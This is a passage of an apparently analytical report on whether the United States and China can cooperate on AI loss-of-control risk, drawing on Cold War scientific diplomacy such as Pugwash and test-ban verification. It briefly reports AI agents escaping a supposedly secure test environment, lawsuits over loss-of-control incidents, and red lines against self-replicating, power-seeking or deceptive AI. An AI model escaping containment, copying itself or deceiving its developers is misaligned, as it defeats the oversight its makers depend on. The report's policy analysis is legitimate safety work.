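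More recent estimates are just as scattered. In September 2026 a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 per cent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has said that an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. These estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases.

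The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the matter open. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the work, and 29 countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel. It reports that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the consequences could be. In February, it judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not yet cause a loss of control.

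That judgement used evidence published before December 2025. New evidence came in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents, described in *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The incidents showed that agents could get out of a supposedly secure test environment, but not that a system could resist being stopped. Someone who already expected disaster could see them as its first stage, while a sceptic could see them as security failures that engineers know how to fix.

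Better evidence may arrive too late to help. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) told the United Nations in its *Preliminary Report* that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions. It also warned that by the time governments have the evidence they need, they may no longer be able to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that governments that act early may instead lock in measures that don't work. With smallpox, by contrast, governments could wait for proof that a vaccine worked before paying for a global campaign.

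### What the two governments say

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. He compared it with warnings about climate change, which he also rejects, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He then softened his tone. In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed robust regulation.

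The Trump administration accepts that misuse of AI is a real danger, even though Trump ridicules the idea of an AI takeover. Xiao points out that in June, before Trump's "hoax" posts, the administration had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. They dealt with cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use of advanced models.

Chinese leaders sound more worried in public. Opening an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi asked how people could get along with thinking machines, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). He said AI must always remain under human control and, as Xiao notes, called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He repeated the point about human control in Washington in September.

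Chinese official documents go into more detail. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, gave more attention to loss of control and to the misuse of open models. Companies don't have to follow the framework, but it shows that Chinese officials consider loss of control a legitimate subject.

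It's harder to tell how much Chinese leaders fear it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials have long used the phrase "secure and controllable" for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. In the same Shanghai speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He probably meant American chip controls. A government that wants AI under control may worry about rogue AI systems, what chatbots tell its citizens, or Washington cutting off its chips.

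Official accounts of meetings don't resolve the question. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump told Xi in September that AI "concerns the future of humanity" (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). Hours earlier, Trump had claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

Each government also has a reason to misstate its beliefs about the danger. The country in the lead can play down the danger to avoid slowing down, and the country behind can exaggerate it to slow the leader. An American official who hears Xi call for human control may therefore suspect a tactic. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches. If Beijing held back a Chinese open-weight model for failing a safety test, American officials would learn more about Chinese beliefs than from another framework.

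### Disagreement within each country

Americans disagree among themselves about AI risk, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly between the United States and China. Trump called an AI takeover a hoax in the same month that American AI executives were warning of catastrophe. California has treated a similar danger as an established harm. In November it sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

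Disagreement in China is less visible because officials rarely contradict one another in public. Xiao notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently begun to discuss AGI openly, emphasizing testing and responsible release. Both companies are trying to build AGI. Chinese ministries that want faster growth from AI have less reason to dwell on the risk than the committees that write safety guidance.

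Disagreement within a country can help cooperation, because worried people on one side can find partners on the other. An American and a Chinese scientist who both put the risk at 20 per cent may understand each other better than either understands a sceptic at home. But domestic disagreement also makes promises less likely to last. If American policy depends on which adviser the president listens to, or on who wins the next election, Beijing has less reason to make a lasting concession in return.

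Disagreement between the two governments causes a different problem, because each has to decide how to respond to a rival that sees different odds.

### When two governments see different odds

In the earlier payoff example, two equal countries each get 50 if both restrain their AI development. If only one races, it gets 100 unless racing causes a disaster. Suppose Country A puts the chance of disaster from racing at 20 per cent and Country B puts it at 60 per cent.

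| | A's estimate of its own payoff (20% risk) | B's estimate of its own payoff (60% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | 40 | 20 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. B would rather show restraint if A did too, but it can see that A will race, so it races as well, because it prefers 20 to nothing. B, the more frightened country, therefore joins a race that it thinks will probably end in disaster. Convincing A that the danger is greater than it thinks would help, but convincing B of that wouldn't, unless B came to think disaster was certain.

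Both countries still prefer mutual restraint to a race. By their own estimates, A would get 50 instead of 40, and B would get 50 instead of 20. They could therefore sign an agreement without settling their argument about the risk, provided inspectors could stop A from cheating.

That changes if the sceptical country is also ahead. If A expects to win 70 per cent of races, it values a race at 70 × 0.8, or 56, and refuses an equal bargain even if inspection is perfect. B could offer better terms, because the country that fears the danger more can concede more and still gain. If restraint gave A 60 and B 40, A would gain 4 compared with a race. B, with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent fear of disaster, values a race at 12, so it would gain 28.

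If China were the worried country, its leaders would be hard to persuade, because they would have to accept a lasting American lead. The bargain would also need strong checks, because A would still expect 80 from racing alone. But the example shows that two governments don't need the same estimate of the danger to find an agreement that both prefer. A shared estimate mainly makes the agreement easier to keep.

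### Acid rain and a treaty signed before the science was settled

European governments disagreed about how much damage air pollution caused when they signed the 1979 convention. In the late 1960s the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén had argued that sulphur from Britain and central Europe was making Scandinavian lakes acidic and killing their fish. A joint study by eleven Western countries concluded in 1977 that sulphur travelled long distances across borders. But Britain and West Germany, two of the largest polluters, still doubted that the sulphur caused as much damage as the Scandinavians claimed, and didn't want to pay for expensive filters.

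The convention avoided the dispute by requiring little. Its members promised gradual cuts only "as far as possible", with no targets. For the joint monitoring, stations on both sides of the Iron Curtain measured pollution by common methods, and centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how much each country was sending to its neighbours. The Soviet Union was secretive about its industry but took part, at first supplying figures on the sulphur crossing its western border instead of full emissions data.

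The Soviet Union also had political reasons to take part. In 1975, Leonid Brezhnev had proposed a European conference on the environment to keep improving relations with the West, and air pollution was one of the less sensitive subjects. Scientific doubt harmed the talks less because neither superpower had much to lose.

Countries agreed to firm cuts later, as beliefs changed. West Germany reversed its position in 1982 after reports that its forests were dying. In 1985 a group of countries agreed in Helsinki to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed their borders by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The Soviet Union signed, which was easier because it could count only the emissions that crossed its borders. Britain and the United States refused, saying the science was still too uncertain.

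The convention is good evidence that rivals can agree to study a disputed danger together, but weaker evidence that they can agree to limit it while the dispute lasts. An AI version might begin with a common definition of an incident and shared counts of how often agents break out of their restrictions, though those counts would depend mostly on reports from the companies responsible. The damage to lakes and forests also built up over years, which gave sceptics time to change their minds, whereas a loss of control over AI might happen too quickly for that.

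### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter resembles loss of control more than acid rain does, because nobody had seen it happen or could safely test it. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to block sunlight. The following year Carl Sagan and four American colleagues estimated that after a large war, temperatures in the middle of continents could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer.

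In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the problem on a more detailed global climate model and also found severe cooling. At a conference in Washington in the autumn of 1983, American scientists discussed the results with Soviet colleagues over a satellite link. The two sets of results were less independent than they seemed, because Aleksandrov had adapted an American climate model and used American estimates of the smoke. An error in those estimates would have affected both.

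In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found that the cooling would probably be much milder than first forecast, though still enough to damage harvests over a wide area. The first estimates had been too confident, but the researchers had identified a danger that military planners had largely ignored.

The two governments drew their own conclusions from the forecast of a nuclear winter, and did not need to agree on it. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, but argued that this strengthened the case for its existing plans, including missile defence. Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him, although historians disagree about how much.

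The episode suggests that American and Chinese scientists could compare forecasts of loss of control over AI without their governments first agreeing on policy. To improve on the nuclear winter work, the two teams would need separate methods and data, so that agreement between them would be stronger evidence. They would also face a difficulty that the climate scientists did not, because forecasts about AI depend on systems that companies are still designing and may keep secret, whereas the physics of smoke is the same in any laboratory.

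### When nobody knows who will gain

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. The political scientist Oran Young argued in a 1989 article, *The Politics of International Regime Formation*, that negotiators often work behind a "veil of uncertainty". If a government can't tell how a rule will affect it, it has a reason to choose one it would find fair in any position. Governments that know exactly who will win and lose tend to argue over their shares.

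Young's uncertainty is about who will benefit from an agreement, not how dangerous the problem is. The students in Magdeburg knew they were all in the same position, but they didn't know how much they needed to contribute, and that doubt gave each of them an excuse to contribute less.

A duty to report AI incidents fits Young's argument well. Neither government knows whether the next AI agent to break into a foreign network will come from the United States or China. Either country could be the victim or the source, so both have reason to want a fair rule. The same is true of a rule about help after an AI-assisted biological attack, since neither knows where terrorists would strike.

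Rivals may find it easier to agree when neither knows which of them would gain. There is little such uncertainty about a limit on frontier models, because Washington and Beijing can both see that American companies are ahead and that a freeze would preserve their lead. The uncertainty would be greater if both governments thought that a breakthrough could come from either country. But an agreement on limits would need inspectors to find out how much computing power each side has and what it is training, and their reports would show both governments who stood to gain.

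## What did Pugwash and other scientists' networks achieve in the Cold War?

Scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain measured acid rain together and compared forecasts of nuclear winter. Some of them also met for decades to discuss nuclear weapons. Both superpowers wanted those weapons, so the meetings are useful evidence about whether experts can help rivals agree on mutual restraint. Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track 2 dialogue.

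### How Pugwash worked

In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet to discuss the danger. The first meeting took two years to arrange, partly because the organisers wanted a politically balanced group, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

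*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the later conferences ran. A small committee, at first made up of American, British and Soviet scientists, decided whom to invite. Delegates received the papers in advance, debated them for three to five days and agreed not to reveal who had said what. The organisers also set aside private rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged dinners, concerts and walks. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

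Soviet delegates could reach their government more easily than their Western counterparts could, because they belonged to the country's scientific elite and some had direct links to the Kremlin. The Western founders were political outsiders whom officials distrusted, so they relied on better-connected colleagues. Washington and London began to take Pugwash more seriously around the time of its Moscow conference in 1960, and people close to power started to attend, including Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. American experts also talked to Soviet counterparts about the coded locks that Kennedy had ordered for nuclear weapons.

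### The partial test ban of 1963

Pugwash meetings laid the groundwork for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, claimed much more in a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, though he was praising his own group to his superiors. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists six agreements that he traced to Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I.

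The clearest link between Pugwash and the test-ban talks concerns underground tests, which the treaty ultimately did not ban. At a private Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that the host country couldn't tamper with. These "black boxes" would record earthquakes and explosions, reducing the need for foreign inspectors. That December Khrushchev took up the idea and offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory, but the governments still couldn't agree on inspections.

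Government scientists had done more for the part of the ban that succeeded. In 1958 government delegations from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on ways to detect tests, including sound waves and radioactive debris. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* notes that politics influenced even these technical discussions, and that the Soviets made political concessions in some of the agreements.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also had strong reasons of their own to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis. The American editor Norman Cousins was another unofficial channel, carrying messages between them from October 1962 to August 1963. Pugwash may have made agreement easier, but there is little evidence that the treaty depended on it.

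### Soviet acceptance of limits on missile defence

In the early 1960s some American scientists concluded that defences against nuclear missiles could make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If a country thought it needed 100 warheads to get through to deter an attack, and its rival built a defence that stopped half of them, it could restore its position by building 200. Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A system that couldn't stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

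American scientists put this argument to their Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met him before and after. A smaller Soviet–American study group that grew out of Pugwash continued the discussion, and Soviet officials attended one of its meetings in December 1967.

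Soviet leaders took longer to accept the argument, if they ever did. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it because he thought it was wrong to object to weapons that protected people. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty.

Soviet scientists may have helped change the leaders' minds, since several had come to accept the argument and had access to the leaders. However, almost no record survives of the advice the leaders received, and American officials made the same case in the formal negotiations. The Soviet leadership also wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and its own missile defences were performing poorly. If the leaders already doubted that such defences would work, they gave up little by signing the treaty.

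### Two explanations of the scientists' influence

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, agree on how to judge evidence and want similar policies. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that one such community formed in the United States and gave rise to nuclear arms control. Its members included physicists who had advised the government and economists such as Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to nuclear strategy. They disagreed on many things but shared opponents, such as strategists who thought the United States should prepare to fight and win a nuclear war.

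In Adler's account, the American government chose this community's ideas as the basis for its negotiations with Moscow. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the ABM Treaty. Pugwash, which Adler called a kind of "switchboard" between the two sides, helped carry them there. The crucial step, however, was for American experts to win the argument in Washington.

*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) focuses more on Moscow and argues that contacts with foreign activists and scientists helped Soviet reformers influence their own government. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". An authoritarian government allowed its scientists less freedom to criticise it, but the right scientist could speak directly to the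 decision-maker.

The two accounts are compatible, since the case against missile defence had to be developed before anyone could make it in Moscow, but they differ over how much Pugwash mattered. If Adler is right that official American policy was the main source of the idea, Soviet leaders would probably have heard it from American negotiators anyway. Evangelista's account gives more weight to Soviet insiders who could present the idea as good for their own country.

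### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The evidence for the scientists' influence is stronger for 1986, when a private American group put instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. Opponents of a test ban had long warned that muffled explosions could escape detection.

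*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three of the physicists involved, describes a joint project to monitor nuclear test sites. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that US and Soviet scientists jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. His host, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had become a close adviser to Gorbachev, got government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. On 9 July the American team arrived in Kazakhstan with its equipment and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

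The seismologists chose instruments that could record unusually fast vibrations, because these can reveal an explosion that an earthquake would otherwise hide. In September 1979, the Soviet Union carried out a test of only half a kiloton, about one-thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, while waves from a distant earthquake were arriving. In a Norwegian recording, the earthquake hid the explosion at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations per second, but the explosion stood out clearly at 3.2 to 5.2. Sensitive stations close to the test site would therefore make cheating harder.

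The project quickly affected American politics. In August the House of Representatives passed a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, and the resulting law also required the government to negotiate a complete test ban. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It still has not come into force, but every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to von Hippel and colleagues.

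The scientists are describing their own achievement, and Gorbachev would probably have found another way to publicise his halt in testing. Still, the Americans needed Soviet permission to install their instruments, and nobody in the American government had arranged it. The scientists gave Gorbachev a way to show openness that his own officials could not have provided alone, because American sceptics would not have trusted a purely Soviet measurement.

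### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. They were trying to settle a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but which neither country had ratified. The Reagan administration had at first rejected the treaty because of doubts about verification, then began to negotiate new procedures in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

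The dispute was partly about rocks. Seismologists estimate the size of a test with a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = c + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant c depends on the geology. The old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the warmer rock beneath Nevada, so a test of the same yield registers a magnitude about 0.35 higher there. An analyst who applied Nevada's constant to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. For example, a legal 100-kiloton test would appear to have an illegal yield of almost 300 kilotons.

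The Soviet Union argued that distant seismometers were good enough for measuring the power of a nuclear test. The United States preferred CORRTEX, a method that requires inspectors at the test site. Engineers bury a cable near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from one end. How fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to work on the problem (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). They settled on two explosions, one in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured each explosion with their own equipment. The results helped negotiators agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) adds that the negotiations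 changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance.

It is harder to credit the private scientists with this success. The participants were government experts, and Washington had its own reasons for proposing the tests. In its statement on the second explosion, the White House called the experiment an American initiative and urged Moscow to accept CORRTEX for routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The stations of 1986 may have helped by getting Soviet officials used to American instruments near a test site, but only the two governments could set off a nuclear bomb to check the measurements.

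### Two decades of preparation for a test ban

Another group of scientists worked on a test ban through official channels for 20 years. Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976 at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and member governments sent seismologists to it. By the summer of 1991 the group had held 32 formal sessions, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991).

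The group had to design a worldwide network that could detect underground tests. Its members began with the technical questions and left their governments to decide whether to ban tests. They tried out their designs in three international exercises, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, countries mainly exchanged summaries of what their stations had detected, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. In August 1986, a month after the American seismologists reached Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the full recordings too, which would let other countries check the analysis.

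When governments finally agreed to negotiate a complete test ban in the 1990s, they told their negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the mandate published by the Acronym Institute. The treaty's monitoring system included 170 seismic stations and a data centre based on the group's experiments. This earlier work meant the negotiators could argue over the treaty's terms without having to invent a way of checking compliance at the same time.

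But the experts could not make governments want a ban. Their methods were largely ready before the United States was willing to negotiate one. Daley also points out that the group worked within existing arms-control institutions.

### The case for doubting the scientists' influence

The Soviet state chose Pugwash delegates it considered politically reliable, briefed them beforehand and questioned them when they returned. Moscow also saw the meetings as a way to promote its policies. Western critics therefore had grounds to suspect that a friendly Soviet physicist was repeating official instructions.

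The meetings had some use despite state control. A delegate whom the Kremlin trusted could carry an American argument back to people who would never have listened to a dissident. Historians have found that Soviet participants tried to stay loyal to their government while cooperating honestly with their foreign colleagues. But the delegates' position makes it hard to tell whether a change in what they said reflected their own thinking or a change in their government's.

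Western participants had mixed motives too. Some wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while others advised the government that built them. Officials used the meetings to learn what the other side was thinking. According to Kraft and Sachse, national loyalties and political posturing were always present at the conferences, especially during crises.

The secrecy that allowed delegates to speak freely also makes their influence hard to prove. They often discussed sensitive matters in person or by telephone and avoided writing them down, and many government records remain classified. Kraft and Sachse therefore advise historians to worry less about proving influence on particular decisions. This advice is reasonable for a history of Pugwash, but anyone who cites Pugwash as a precedent for cooperation has to show that it affected what governments did.

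The seismic stations in Kazakhstan and the expert group's part in the test-ban treaty suggest that scientists' networks had some effect, though many observers think they had almost none and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. When leaders acted on the scientists' ideas, they usually already wanted something similar. Gorbachev had halted nuclear tests before the American seismologists arrived, and Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement before he signed one on missile defence.

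### When the networks mattered

The scientists had the most influence when one of them could reach a receptive leader. Velikhov got approval for the seismic stations in a weekend, while Cochran and his allies needed six years to get a testing halt through the Senate. Access alone was not enough, because a leader who opposed a test ban could have listened and done nothing.

Governments also needed what the scientists knew. A president needed seismologists to help judge whether the Soviet Union was hiding a nuclear test. Soviet leaders asked Velikhov to review plans for space-based missile defences because he had developed high-powered lasers. Experts from both countries could check the answers to these questions, which made it easier to separate technical disagreements from political ones.

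Scientists needed repeated meetings to persuade one another. One conference in India did not convince the Soviet delegation, and the Group of Scientific Experts needed several full-scale exercises to find out which methods worked. Some delegates became friends, including Joseph Rotblat of Britain and the Soviet chemist Aleksandr Topchiev. Such friendships helped keep contacts going when relations between their governments were bad.

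The networks depended on official tolerance in both countries. Soviet scientists needed permission to travel, and the NRDC needed American permission to send its seismometers abroad. The NRDC's chairman had contacts in the Reagan administration who helped speed up the approval. American Pugwash scientists also faced suspicion at home, and eventually refused Eaton's money because his friendship with Khrushchev made them look like Soviet sympathisers.

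Finally, the scientists had few commercial secrets to protect. Most of the seismologists worked for universities or public institutes, and no company would lose customers if a rival learned to tell a bomb from an earthquake. They still had to avoid military secrets, often by taking measurements from outside. In July 1989 Velikhov arranged for American scientists to join a test aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet warship carrying a nuclear-armed cruise missile. A Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead from up to 70 metres away, and nobody had to open the missile or explain how the warhead worked.

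## Do ties between US and Chinese AI researchers work in the same way?

Cold War scientists had few chances to work with colleagues from the other side, and Soviet scientists needed permission each time. American and Chinese AI researchers study at the same universities, write papers together and build on each other's models. If scientists' influence depended on how many of them knew each other, AI researchers would have far more influence than the members of Pugwash did.

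### How many ties there are

Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2 per cent in 2021. Newer counts suggest a plateau. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, Wired magazine found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors from institutions in both countries, or about 3 per cent each year.

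Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most common foreign partner in AI safety and has remained so since. But Americans wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024, when governments were starting to take AI safety seriously, because the data for those years were incomplete.

Many of the closest ties are inside American laboratories. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied leading researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most Chinese researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions.

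Researchers in each country also use the other's open-weight models, though they can download them without talking to the developers. In Wired's 2025 sample, 63 papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models, and 106 papers with Chinese authors used Meta's Llama models.

Most contact between US and Chinese AI researchers has little to do with safety, and some of it has made AI much more capable. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train very deep neural networks.

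### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in October 2023. FAR.AI, an American research organisation, ran the first meeting and described it in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum now runs the series. There have been five meetings so far, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and the participants agreed a public statement at each.

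| Meeting | Some of the signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Coordinated action on AI safety, with a third of AI research spending devoted to it |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 people, including Bengio, Yao, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister | Five red lines: AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
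| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao | Proof from developers that their systems will not cross red lines, and an international body to coordinate national authorities |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Fu | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

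The scientists have themselves invoked the Cold War as a precedent, writing in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that "humanity again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe". Some of their early demands would have required real restraint. At the first meeting, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell said that those who couldn't should not build it, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the later meeting in Venice, suggests that countries could enforce global standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

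Company executives have signed too. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance supported the red lines in 2024, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* points out that the statement bound neither company to any safety measure. StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed in Shanghai. A year later, American security agencies accused StepFun and other companies of distilling American models.

By 2026 the scientists were concentrating on AI-enabled attacks, which officials find easier to discuss, and treating loss of control mainly as a later danger. The full London text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that terrorists and criminals with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating the response. They also wanted governments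 and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds of AI ability that would trigger testing and delayed release.

### Have the dialogues changed policy?

Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the IDAIS statements when writing policies and regulations (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). But he didn't name a particular policy, and he helped found the dialogues. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), also credits unofficial talks with informing later official negotiations.

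Chinese documents are better evidence. China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out six months after the Beijing meeting, and its warnings about self-copying and power seeking match two of the scientists' red lines. But the committee that wrote it could have found these ideas elsewhere. Safety researchers had discussed them for years, and China had already signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

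The Shanghai AI Laboratory has turned similar red lines into tests. In July 2025 it published a framework for severe risks, including self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, and tested 18 models against it. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, helped write the framework and describes it in its *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI's chief executive and several of the laboratory's scientists signed the Shanghai statement the same week. This is the clearest link between the dialogues and practice, although no Chinese developer has to use the framework.

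The scientists can also reach Chinese leaders. Participants in the Shanghai meeting presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members. Another Chinese scientist, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly in July that self-improving AI could escape human control.

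A year later, in a July 2026 speech, President Xi himself raised the danger of losing control over AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists hosted by Stanford, calls this his first known reference to the subject. It adds that Chinese leaders may not mean the alignment problems that worry safety researchers, since a party journal had just defined human control much more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement. The scientists may have helped put the subject on Xi's agenda, but there is no public record of who persuaded him.

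Their influence is less visible in American policy. The London signatories wanted legal requirements, but five months later the White House settled for a voluntary accord with six companies. The best-known Western participants are also poorly placed to lobby Washington. Bengio and Hinton work in Canada and Russell is a university professor, whereas company executives such as Altman can speak to the president directly.

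### Other unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, with Fu Ying leading the Chinese side. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in the dialogue had discussed military AI for five years by then and may have contributed to the agreement. But neither president wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, so each could have reached that position without the dialogue.

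Other groups work on narrower subjects. In July 2025, researchers from Concordia AI, Carnegie, Tsinghua and Oxford held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination, under rules that barred participants from revealing who said what. American and Chinese scientists also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. It addresses how AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

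Contact between government safety institutes is more limited. The United States launched an international network of them in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. China introduced its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, three months later, and an official confirmed in July 2025 that the government had supported its creation. The two sides can meet in Singapore. Scientists from both countries sat on the steering committee for a meeting there in May 2026. The meeting produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Research priorities are easier to agree on than red lines because they don't require anyone to give anything up.

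People who run such dialogues tend to think well of them. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, called them a promising way to reduce large risks, and Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum. The longer record of dialogue between American and Chinese nuclear scientists is a harder test of whether such dialogues help.

### The nuclear laboratory exchange

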